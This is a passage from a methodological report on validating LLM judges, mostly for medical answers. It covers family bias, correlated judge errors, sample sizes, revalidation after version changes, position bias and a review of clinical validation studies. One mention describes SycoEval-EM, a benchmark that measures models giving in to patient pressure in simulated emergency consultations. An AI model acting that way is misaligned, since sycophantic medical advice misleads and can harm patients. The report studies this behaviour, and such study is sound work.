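The simplest remedy is to choose a judge unrelated to any of the candidates. This prevents family bias, but the judge can still favour answers that experts would not. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 157 messages from prostate cancer patients. Half the replies came from the Mayo Clinic's care team and half from a bot based on GPT-4. Clinicians rated the bot higher for empathy but the care team higher for completeness, correctness and clarity. Gemini 1.5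 Pro and Llama 3.1 rated the bot higher on all four. Neither judge is related to GPT-4, so they may favour machine-written text in general. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

A second judge can also review the first one's reasoning. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on exam questions with misleading hints added. When the hint was a user suggesting a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-72B alone was right 65.5% of the time. Adding GLM-5 as a reviewer raised this to 89%, but adding GPT-4o lowered it to 64%. GPT-4o was still the best reviewer for the other three kinds of hint. A reviewer from another family therefore doesn't always help, and a team has to test the particular pair on the errors it cares about. The study also doesn't clearly show that other families make better reviewers, because its same-family test started from a much smaller model.

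A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, like the ensemble in *LEXam*. If each candidate has one judge from its own family on the jury, the judges' biases only partly cancel out, because some judges are much more biased than others. If the eight judges in the study by Ansari and colleagues averaged their rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking of itself would raise its average position by about 0.37 places (2.94/8), while Qwen 3.8 27B's would raise its own by only 0.04. In a jury of three, GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking of itself would raise its average position by about one place.

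Awuni and colleagues found that when a jury was unbalanced, with one judge from the same family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced four-judge panel. Family bias doesn't explain all of that difference, because removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2% and 13% of outcomes.

The bigger limitation is that judges make many of the same mistakes. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect, as with validation cases that share a question, gives the equivalent number of independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were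 independent, this would be expected on fewer than one.

Using judges from different model families makes their errors overlap somewhat less. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, two judges are worth 1.3 independent ones if they share a family and 1.5 if they don't. Family may matter even less on other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth only 3.5 independent ones, and family alone didn't explain their shared errors.

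These three studies cover general or commercial tasks, but the medical results are consistent with them. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the jury matched the specialists' rankings less closely than either Gemini or Claude did alone. In the missing-information study, all four judges approved 31 of the 50 replies that the clinicians graded. Of those 31, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter and the more lenient one about a sixth.

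Stricter voting rules may help. Afrasyab found a kappa of 0.56 with the stricter clinician when a reply needed all four votes to pass, and 0.30 when it needed only two. But Grok alone reached 0.55, and the intervals were wide. Requiring unanimous approval counteracts leniency, but it would reduce accuracy if the judges were already too strict.

### How to test a judge for family bias

The best check for family bias uses expert labels on answers from every family that the judge will grade. The judge's error on each answer is its verdict minus the expert's, with accept as 1 and reject as 0. An error of +1 means the judge accepted a bad answer, and −1 means it rejected a good one. General leniency raises the average error for every family, while family bias raises it more for the judge's own family. If that family's answers deserve higher scores, those scores don't raise the average error, because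 the experts give them too.

The number of answers needed in each group for 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, is

*n* = 2 × *v* × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *v* is the variance of the error and *d* is the difference to detect. A judge with 90% agreement has a variance of about 0.1. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 630 labelled answers from the judge's own family and 630 from other families. At seven minutes per answer, that is 147 hours of expert time. With 200 answers in each group, the test can reliably detect only a difference of about 9 points.

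A comparison needs fewer answers if all the models answer the same questions, because some questions are hard to grade whichever model answers them. If the errors on two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, a paired comparison needs about 440 answers per group instead of 630.

A judge's average error can be misleading when one family's answers are much better. The judge in the 200-answer example overrates weak models and slightly underrates very good ones. If 90% of its own family's answers are good and 60% of the others are, its average error is −1.5 points for its own family and +9 points for the others. The judge seems biased against its own family, although it treats equally good answers the same way.

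The team should therefore also compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity between the groups. Detecting a drop in specificity from about 0.70 to 0.60 takes roughly 330 bad answers in each group. If a fifth of answers are bad, that means sampling about 1,650 random answers per group.

A second judge from a different model family should grade the same answers, which takes no extra expert time. If only the related judge overrates its family's answers, family bias is the better explanation. If both judges overrate them by the same amount, the cause is more likely to be something about the answers themselves, such as their length or style.

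A team without enough labels can still compare how related and unrelated judges rank the same answers. If the rankings differ widely, the team has good reason to replace the related judge or have experts review those answers. Similar rankings are weaker evidence, because the judges may all be making the same mistake.

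## Whether a validation holds for new models, cases and judge versions

A validation tests one version of a judge, with one prompt and one criterion, on a particular mix of cases and candidate models. Any of these can change after the study ends, and some changes are much easier to check than others.

If only the judge model, its settings or its prompt changes, the expert labels are still valid, and the team can run the new judge on the old validation set to see whether its error rates have changed. If the criterion changes, the old labels can't show whether the judge applies the new one correctly. New cases or candidate models may bring mistakes that the old set didn't contain, so experts have to label some of the new answers.

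A judge's sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when only the share of bad answers changes, so a new mix of cases isn't always a problem. But if the bad answers also become harder to spot, specificity falls, and a validation set of easy cases can't be used to measure the drop.

### When the cases get harder

Li and colleagues' review of 134 healthcare studies mentions a judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 that had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on unaltered medical concepts but only 0.24 on altered ones. The original study is less alarming than these figures, which suggest that the judge fails as soon as the text changes.

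Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, built a simulated patient to test an AI tool that helps people choose an antidepressant. They checked whether the simulated patient correctly expressed the diagnoses and treatments in its profile. It nearly always did, so labelling every concept "accurate" would have produced high agreement. To make the test harder, they replaced some concepts with similar but clinically different ones, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension". A nurse and a psychology graduate labelled 1,786 concepts, including 292 altered ones, and an LLM judge labelled the same set.

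The 0.78 covers all 1,786 concepts, not just the unaltered ones as the review suggests, and the 0.24 covers only the 292 altered ones. Kappa between the two people fell almost as far, from 0.73 to 0.30. The altered concepts were hard for both the people and the judge, and the judge did about as well as a second person.

The study's other figures imply that the judge and the people disagreed about roughly 6% of all concepts and 22% of the altered ones. Many judgments in the full set require telling an altered concept from an unaltered one, which is often easy. For the altered concepts, the judge has to decide whether the patient still expressed each one acceptably, and a vague remark about blood pressure, for instance, could fit either diagnosis.

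A team that needs a judge to catch subtle substitutions should therefore give more weight to the 0.24. The 0.78 doesn't describe the study's main results either. Altered concepts made up 16% of the validation set, but the judge marked only 88 of the 8,210 concepts in the main results (1.1%) as inaccurate. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of accurate concepts, about 40 of those 88 would be false alarms.

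The validation set can also be easier than the cases the judge will grade. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) used a panel of three LLM judges to find mistakes in machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. One of the researchers labelled 300 translations to validate the panel. The panel then graded only the 1,203 translations that differed most from published human versions, but 200 of the 300 validation translations differed too little to be in that group.

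Pairs of judges agreed on 81% to 86% of translations in the validation set and 75% to 82% of the harder translations. A drop like this is a useful warning that a team can detect without expert labels, but it won't reveal mistakes the judges share. The validation set contained only 15 major errors, of which the panel caught 10, so the panel's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 85%.

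### When the criterion or the judge version changes

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, whose ranks changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks according to the abstract, but ranking them by the published kappas gives a change of 15 places for Llama 3.3 70B. MiniMax M2.7 moved in the opposite direction, from 17th on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench.

Some of this movement is noise, because judges ranked next to each other on MT-Bench differed by less than 0.01 in kappa on average. But Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly equal kappas on MT-Bench (0.465 and 0.489) and very different ones on JudgeBench (0.283 and 0.875). Predicting people's preferences, as on MT-Bench, is a different skill from recognising correct answers, as on JudgeBench. A judge that can predict which of two contract summaries lawyers will prefer may still miss a wrong date in one of them.

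Replacing a judge with a newer version can make it worse. In the same data, GPT-5.4-mini, which came out 11 months after GPT-4.1-mini, had a lower kappa on both MT-Bench (0.376 against 0.432) and JudgeBench (0.372 against 0.466), and the two were almost equal on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues turned off the newer model's reasoning to keep the comparison fair, which may have lowered its kappa. Settings like this are part of the judge version, so a validation with reasoning off doesn't cover the same model with reasoning on.

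Providers can also update a hosted model without telling its users. Norman and colleagues warn about this, but they ran all their tests within five weeks and didn't measure it. Their results are good evidence that versions differ, but they don't show how often or how much a hosted judge changes without notice.

### Why repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

Test–retest reliability is how well a judge agrees with itself when it grades the same cases again. It's cheap to measure because it needs no experts, but it can only rule a judge out, since a judge can give the same wrong score every time.

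A judge that gives the same accept-or-reject verdict on 82% of cases when it grades them twice can be right at most 90% of the time. This is because a judge with a 0.9 chance of being right on each case repeats its verdict with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If its mistakes are spread unevenly across cases, the limit is lower. High repeatability doesn't guarantee any accuracy, since a program that accepts everything is perfectly repeatable.

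Some judges give different verdicts when the same prompt is repeated. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each with identical prompts and settings. Qwen3-32B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. On the simpler task of deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha across runs ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen.

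Turning off random sampling makes a model's output nearly repeatable, but it didn't make the judges more accurate. On the summary task, Qwen's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.4% in a typical run and 79.2% without sampling. A majority vote over three runs raised it to 80.6%, and the other two models gained a little over two points from voting. A team that plans to use a majority vote should validate the vote rather than a single run.

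Norman and colleagues turned sampling off and found two judges that gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs but had strong position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge that never calls ties would choose the first answer half the time. They measured position bias as how far a judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from one half.

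| Judge | Test–retest reliability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |

If Qwen declared no ties, swapping the order of the answers changed its choice of winner in at least 38% of pairs (twice 0.192), and it made the same mistake nearly every time.

Ties may inflate this measure, because they lower the first answer's win rate even when order has no effect. Without ties, Llama 3.3 70B's position bias of 0.057 would mean that swapping the answers changed its winner in at least 11% of pairs, but the study reports a change in only 7.7%. Teams should also report the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, which is easier to interpret.

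That share also depends on the cases. Across 16 judges, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. The share rose from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini but fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A team that compares pairs of answers should therefore test for position bias on its own cases.

### Revalidating a judge for newer models

A large validation can still cover only one candidate model. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark in English and Chinese, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The judge agreed with trained annotators on 3,685 of 3,864 rubric items, or 95.4%. But all the answers came from GLM-5. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a full validation for other models' outputs, and more labels on GLM-5's answers wouldn't make it one.

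Zhang and Coston faced this problem when they added newer models to their study of risk-prediction code. They kept the same judge, Claude Opus 4.8, and the same rubric. With the first models, the judge's kappa with a researcher had been at least 0.8 in all 20 combinations of criterion, field and developer that they tested. For the newer models, a researcher labelled three more samples:

- **Core:** 105 responses, covering five models, seven prompts and three fields, chosen before the judge's verdicts were available.
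- **Challenge:** 45 responses, nine from each model, chosen because they used unusual methods or were hard to score.
- **Late-added:** 21 responses from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which replaced Sonnet 5 in the study after the other two samples were complete.

The table shows how often the judge and the researcher agreed.

| Criterion | First models | Core | Challenge | Late-added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
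| Code uses a suitable method | 250/250 | 104/105 | 45/45 | 21/21 |
| Response acknowledges the statistical problem | 234/252 | 95/105 | 39/45 | 20/21 |
| Explanation describes the code accurately | 245/251 | 102/105 | 43/45 | 20/21 |
| Whether the response claims to estimate the right quantity | 240/250 | 92/105 | 40/45 | 16/21 |
| Response names a key assumption | 137/144 | 98/105 | 40/45 | 18/21 |

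In the core sample, the validation held for some criteria but not others. Agreement about the code was still almost perfect. But disagreement about what the responses claimed to estimate rose from 4% to 12%, and kappa was 0.756, below the target of 0.8. Skewed labels can't fully explain the low kappa, because raw agreement fell too.

The challenge sample tested the judge on cases that were too rare in the core sample. The judge got the unusual code right every time. It had missed all three inaccurate explanations in the core sample, so it was unclear whether it could spot any. In the challenge sample it caught two, but the figures don't show whether it also missed two others or flagged two that the researcher considered accurate.

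The late-added sample had only 21 claims, too few for a firm conclusion. The judge agreed on 16 of them, which could be chance or a real problem with Sonnet 5.5. Even agreement on all 21 would have been compatible with a true disagreement rate of 13%. More labels would have been worthwhile for this criterion.

Zhang and Coston kept the judge, which was reasonable for their main finding about code. Their finding that newer models rarely make misleading claims is less secure, because it also relies on the weaker criteria of what a response claims and whether its explanation is accurate. When prompts described the decision setting, the judge found only 2 misleading claims in 1,350 responses. The true number could be much higher, because the judge missed inaccurate explanations in the core sample. One researcher also produced all the labels, so there is no human baseline.

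### A procedure for revalidation

A team can prepare for these changes when it first validates the judge:

1. Record the exact model version, prompt and settings, and use a version that the provider promises not to change, if there is one.
2. Keep a sealed set of expert-labelled cases that nobody uses to tune the prompt. Run the judge on it after every change, and at regular intervals if the provider hosts the model.
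3. For each new candidate model, have experts label a random sample of its answers and a separate set of difficult ones. Report the two separately, because the difficult set doesn't represent typical answers.
4. Write down in advance which results will trigger a full revalidation.

A fall in overall agreement shouldn't be the trigger, because a judge can get worse at rejecting bad answers while agreement stays the same. Suppose an update makes the judge from the 200-answer example more lenient. It now accepts the 8 good answers it used to reject and 8 more of the bad ones. Agreement is still 90%, but specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50. The team should count every changed verdict, compare that total with how many normally change between identical runs, and check sensitivity and specificity separately.

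| What happens | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version, prompt or setting | Rerun the sealed set | Evidence that versions differ, sometimes for the worse |
| Sensitivity or specificity falls below the team's limit | Stop using the scores and revalidate fully | Judgment about how much harm is acceptable |
| New candidate model | Label some of its answers | Evidence from the risk-prediction study and tests of family bias |
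| Harder or different cases | Label a sample of them | Evidence from the altered concepts |
| New criterion | Validate it from the start | Evidence that judges good at one task can be poor at another |
| Several months without a known change | Rerun the sealed set | Judgment, because none of these studies measured unannounced updates |

The exact numbers are mostly judgment too. Norman and colleagues advise using at least three repeat runs and two benchmarks, and say a judge with test–retest reliability above 0.95 should also have position bias below 0.10. These are sensible defaults, but the study doesn't test whether teams that follow them make better decisions.

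The number of labels for a new candidate model is easier to justify, because the sample-size formulas for a first validation also apply. For a safety criterion, the team should keep labelling until it has enough bad answers to estimate specificity. Physicians should keep checking the new model's answers until then.

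## What validation studies in medicine found

LLM judges in medicine come close to physicians when they check answers against explicit criteria, but do much worse when they must identify what an answer left out. The evidence is uneven, and some of the best-known figures are easy to misread.

Four studies report good agreement. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to score machine-written summaries of patient records. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) validated VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) checked a Mayo Clinic chatbot's replies to surgical patients. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language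 models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark whose judge applies physician-written criteria.

Other results are mixed or poor. The MedQADE benchmark (Philipp and colleagues) covers short answers to German medical exam questions. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) used questions from community health workers in Rwanda. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice missing information. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) measures whether models give in to pressure in simulated emergency consultations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) had judges decide whether a machine-written reply to a physician's question agreed with the specialist's reply.

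| Study | Cases | Expert reference | Result (95% interval) | Human baseline | What the design supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues | 40 summaries | Median of seven physicians | ICC 0.818 (0.772–0.854) | ICC 0.867 in an earlier study of the scoring form | Comparing summaries by the median of repeated runs |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 simulated conversations, five ratings each | Majority of three clinicians | Alpha 0.81 (0.75–0.87) | Alpha 0.77 (0.71–0.82) | Measuring overall safety, with some harmful replies missed |
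| Collaco and colleagues | 1,285 interactions from 112 patients | Two physicians, with discussion and a third if needed | Kappa 0.852 (0.823–0.882) | In the supplement only | Monitoring this one chatbot |
| Zhao and colleagues | 159 items, 1,296 verdicts | Majority of three physicians | Kappa 0.861; macro-F1 0.930 (0.915–0.945) | Kappa 0.810; macro-F1 0.904 (0.888–0.919) | Grading one model's answers to laboratory cases |
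| Philipp and colleagues | 200 questions, five answers each | Majority of ten physicians | Kappa 0.694 (0.619–0.754) for the best of nine judges | Kappa 0.709 (0.668–0.746) | Grading short exam answers |
| Williams and colleagues | Health workers' questions, 11 criteria | Six clinicians | Best judge equivalent on 4 criteria | The six clinicians | Choosing which criteria to automate |
| DeLucia and colleagues | 540 and 1,281 answers | Omissions marked by clinicians, or physicians' criteria applied by GPT-4.1 | AUC 0.49–0.66 | None | Rejecting these judges for triage |
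| *SycoEval-EM* | 95 conversations | Two physicians, compared separately | Kappa 0.874 and 0.771 on appropriate refusals | Kappa 0.895 | Spotting models that give in |
| Wu and colleagues | 40 consultations | Majority of three physicians | Kappa 0.75 (0.47–0.90) for the best judge | Fleiss' kappa 0.456 | Showing that the judge beats chance |

### What an ICC of 0.818 describes

Croxford and colleagues used a nine-item scoring form covering qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven physicians scored a set of summaries with it, though not all seven scored every summary. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored each of the 40 test summaries seven times. The ICC of 0.818 compares the median of the physicians' scores with the median of the judge's seven runs.

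The study used ICC(3,k), which measures the consistency of scores averaged across several raters. If the two raters are the physicians' median and the judge's median, the single-rater ICC is about 0.69. A hospital that runs the judge once, instead of taking the median of seven runs, would probably get a somewhat lower ICC.

Because this ICC measures consistency, it is also unaffected by any constant difference between the judge's scores and the physicians'. The judge scored more leniently than the physicians, typically giving the same score or one point more. Krippendorff's alpha, which does account for such differences, was 0.677.

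The interval from 0.772 to 0.854 is probably too narrow. Its width is about what 300 independent scores would give, so the calculation seems to have treated each item on a summary's form as a separate case. Scores on the same form can be correlated, because a confusing summary can lose points for organisation, usefulness and comprehensibility at once.

The judge may be about as close to the panel as a single physician is, although the physicians' ICC of 0.867 makes it look slightly worse. If 0.867 describes the average of seven physicians, the ICC for one physician is only about 0.48, and that physician's scores would correlate at about 0.64 with the average of the other six, compared with 0.69 for the judge. Croxford and colleagues also replaced each physician in turn with the judge and found no significant change in the ICC, but this is weaker evidence because replacing one rater in seven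 can't change the ICC much.

The study also tested a panel of o3-mini judges, with one instructed to score high and another to score low. The panel's ICC was lower than the single judge's, at 0.768, but its scores didn't differ significantly from the physicians'. A team that chose by ICC alone would pick the single judge, even though it was the more lenient of the two options.

### High agreement with some harmful replies missed

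In VERA-MH, three of six clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They could rate each dimension as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant.

GPT-4o, the main judge, had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating, while the clinicians had an alpha of 0.77 with one another. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge was more reliable than a clinician, because a majority rating from three people contains fewer careless mistakes than one person's ratings. When Bentley and colleagues added the judge to the clinicians as one more rater, alpha was 0.76, so the judge still did well, agreeing with the clinicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

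Clinicians gave 106 ratings of "high potential for harm" by majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha of the judges, 0.82, but caught the fewest of these, 82 (77%). GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and caught 90 (85%). The difference in the number caught could be due to chance, but a safety team should care more about how many harmful replies a judge catches than about its alpha.

Agreement also depended on which chatbot was being rated. GPT-4o's alpha with the majority was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on conversations with the newer Gemini 3. The other judges showed a similar pattern, and the clinicians were also most consistent on GPT-4o, so the gap can't be due only to GPT-4o favouring its own replies. Practice ratings had already suggested that chatbots with longer, more complex replies are harder to rate.

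Language models simulated the people at risk, and clinicians found their way of communicating only "somewhat realistic". The models were instructed how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of disclosure matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the judge would handle real conversations in which someone only hints at suicide.

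### Checking answers against explicit criteria

Collaco and colleagues used real patients' questions. Two physicians independently decided whether each question was within the chatbot's scope and whether it had responded properly, by answering, declining or directing the patient to emergency care. The team refined the judge's prompt on 132 simulated questions and correctly froze it before grading the real ones.

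| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

The judge's sensitivity was 94.6% and its specificity 90.2%, which are strong results on a large sample with plenty of bad replies. The confidence intervals don't account for each patient contributing about 11 interactions, but this probably doesn't matter much. If the correlation between interactions from the same patient were 0.05, the 1,285 interactions would be equivalent to about 840 independent ones.

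The study has two bigger limitations. The judge and the chatbot were both Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share mistakes. The physicians' "incorrect" category also included cases where the chatbot had no answer because its search had failed. A judge can spot these failures much more easily than a subtly wrong medication instruction, and the study doesn't report them separately.

Collaco and colleagues reviewed the 50 good replies that the judge rejected. For half of them, the judge required a more complete or specific answer than the physicians did. They didn't review the 35 bad replies that the judge accepted, although those matter more for patients.

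Med Evidence Bench gives the judge an even narrower task. Physicians broke each ideal answer into small criteria, and the judge decides whether the answer being graded meets each one. Zhao and colleagues compared the judge with the majority of three physicians. They also compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. The judge scored 0.861 and the physicians 0.810, a fairer comparison than most because both were measured against similar standards.

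The study also reports macro-F1 scores for six stages of clinical reasoning. F1 combines the share of met criteria that the judge finds with the share of its "met" verdicts that are right, and macro-F1 averages this with the same measure for unmet criteria. The judge did best on calculations (0.968) and worst on applying evidence to the patient (0.848). It scored at least slightly higher than the average physician on every stage except detecting critical errors, where it scored 0.906 and the physicians averaged 0.930. Critical errors are where a hospital would least want a judge to fall short, but the judge's interval there (0.825 to 0.970) includes the physicians' average, so the gap may be noise.

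All the answers used to validate the judge came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the judge later graded ten models. The validation also covered only cases built from real laboratory reports, not the simpler written scenarios that make up more than half of the benchmark.

HealthBench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, used 262 physicians, the most experts of any study in the MedJUDGE review by Li and colleagues. Its developers compared several models' verdicts on whether answers met the criteria with physicians' verdicts, and GPT-4.1 had the highest F1. This supports using GPT-4.1 to apply criteria that physicians have already written, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could decide what a good answer needs.

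### MedQADE and the right human baseline

MedQADE contains 3,800 questions, each with answers from five models. Ten physicians independently graded the answers to a core set of 200 questions, and at least two of them graded the answers to each remaining question. Nine LLM judges graded all the answers. Both physicians and judges could see a reference answer and could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain.

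On the core set, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709. No LLM judge reached that level when compared with the majority of all ten. Gemini 3 Flash came closest at 0.694, followed by GPT-5.4 Mini at 0.616, and the weakest, Gemma 3 4B, had a kappa of 0.327. Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of only 0.612, but this is not a fair benchmark for the judges because a single colleague is a much noisier standard than a majority of ten.

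Gemini 3 Flash may well be as good as a typical physician at this task, since the intervals overlap. But overlap doesn't prove equivalence, and the judge could be nearly 0.1 worse than the physicians' average. Each answer also only had to fill one gap in a sentence, and longer clinical advice leaves much more room for disagreement.

Combining judges into a jury didn't help. The best combination of five judges had a kappa of 0.695, practically the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers chose that combination using the same 200 questions they used to score it.

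The physicians and judges differed most in how often they abstained. Raters were instructed to abstain only when they lacked the expertise to grade an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two best judges, never abstained, and five others abstained at most 0.51% of the time. The two weakest judges abstained more often, but not much more on hard questions than on easy ones.

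A hospital therefore can't rely on these judges to flag the answers that need a specialist. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it told the judges that they had medical expertise and then asked them to abstain if they lacked it. More abstentions would help only if the judges abstained on the answers they were likely to grade wrongly, and the study didn't test whether they did.

### What MedQADE shows about family bias

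Five of the judges had also written the answers under test. Four of them rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B rated its own 4.4 points more harshly. In five of six comparisons, judges were also more favourable to another model from their own family, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 6.2 points harsher on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The intervals for all 11 differences excluded zero.

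Gaps this large could change a ranking, because the two best models were only 9.4 points apart. By the physicians' labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 66.0% of questions correctly and GPT-5 Nano answered 56.6%.

But these figures compare judges with other judges, not with physicians. Part of each gap may therefore be general leniency, and a judge that differs from weaker judges may be right. MedQADE has physician labels for 98% of its 19,000 answers, so its data could also be used to test the judges directly against physicians.

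### The same verdict for different reasons

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could tell when an answer to a patient left out something important. They used Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM (a Llama model with extra biomedical training) and GPT-5 Mini as judges, with several scoring methods, on two datasets. The first contained answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, and clinicians had marked each omission and how much harm it could do. The second was a selection from HealthBench.

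The judges in the study did badly at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Their AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, was between 0.49 and 0.56 on the first dataset and between 0.50 and 0.66 on HealthBench. Guessing would give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all answers.

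Some judges scored much better on other measures. With one scoring method, GPT-5 Mini caught 93% of the incomplete answers in the first dataset, but only 35% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, compared with 34% of all answers. These figures imply that it flagged about nine answers in ten. Adding examples to the prompt made the judges flag more answers but barely improved their ability to tell which were incomplete.

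Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they cited the same omission only 24.6% of the time. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% of cases and were entirely different in the remaining 30.2%. In one example about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing list of symptoms and conditions that should rule out exercise. This mismatch does no harm if the verdict is only used to calculate a pass rate, but a developer who uses the judge's explanation to improve the answer will leave the clinician's concern unaddressed.

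The 24.6% figure is uncertain because GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges in the study, decided whether the reasons matched, with only a few hand-labelled examples in its prompt. It's also hard to know how low the figure is without knowing how often two clinicians would name the same omission.

Another weakness of the HealthBench result is that no physician directly judged whether the answers were complete. GPT-4.1 applied the physicians' criteria, and the study counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of them. When the other judges received the same criteria, their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues rightly excluded this result, because it mostly shows that language models agree with one another when they use the same checklist. Still, it is consistent with the better results from Med Evidence Bench. A judge may be able to confirm that an answer mentions a given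 warning sign but not identify which warning sign a physician would consider missing.

### How little 40 cases can show

Wu and colleagues used 40 real electronic consultations, in which a physician asks a specialist for written advice. Three physicians decided whether GPT-4.1's reply in each case agreed with the specialist's. The majority said it did in 20 cases and didn't in the other 20, so a judge would match the majority half the time by chance. The best LLM judge's kappa of 0.75 therefore means that it matched the majority on 35 cases.

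The interval from 0.47 to 0.90 covers raw agreement from about 74% to 95%. A judge at the bottom of that range makes five times as many mistakes as one at the top. About 170 cases would have narrowed the interval to ±0.10.

The sample is also too small to show which of the four judges was best. DeepSeek R1 came first, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.70 corresponds to 34 matches, only one fewer. The study used the same cases to pick the winner and to calculate its kappa, so the figure for DeepSeek R1 is probably a little too high.

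If the published F1 of 0.89 was calculated with "agrees" as the positive verdict, only one set of counts fits: the judge accepted all 20 replies that agreed with the specialist and 5 of the 20 that didn't. All its mistakes would then be lenient, which can't be determined from kappa. Its specificity would be 0.75, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so it might miss between a tenth and nearly half of the conflicting replies.

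The comparison with physicians is more encouraging than the interval. The study compares the judge's kappa of 0.75 with the physicians' 0.69 to 0.90, but the physicians' figures are inflated because each physician's vote counted toward the majority. Pairs of physicians had kappas of 0.34, 0.57 and 0.59, and the judge's kappas with the same three people were 0.55, 0.61 and 0.65. The judge may have been as good as a fourth physician, but 40 cases are too few to tell.

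Some recent validations are smaller still. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a system that writes reports on rare diseases, has 30 paired assessments from only 10 cases. It counts a judge and a clinician as agreeing if their scores are within two points on a ten-point scale. If both picked scores from 7 to 10 at random, they would agree 87.5% of the time. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* had four clinicians check the judge on nine answers. The researchers chose these to cover a wide range of quality, which makes good and bad answers easier to tell apart. Even perfect agreement on nine randomly chosen answers would be compatible with a disagreement rate of 28%.

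A larger sample doesn't help if the experts aren't independent of the judge's standard. In Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist and an ophthalmology resident rated 640 answers to eye-care questions. The senior ophthalmologist had also written the reference answers that the judges used. If a reference answer contained a mistake, it could mislead the judges, and their scores could still appear to agree with an expert's.

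### Which criteria judges match

LLM judges do best on criteria that a reader can check by pointing to something in the text. In *SycoEval-EM*, a panel of three judges agreed closely with two physicians (kappas of 0.957 and 0.936) on whether a model gave in to the patient. The psychosis-safety judge's perfect kappa was for spotting a missing referral, and the perfect kappa in RubricsTree was for questions about health data. A review by Genovese and colleagues found high agreement on factual support and internal consistency but lower agreement on empathy and perceived harm. In one counselling study it covers, GPT-4's scores for the emotional bond between counsellor and client correlated only weakly to moderately with human scores (about 0.47), even with detailed guidelines.

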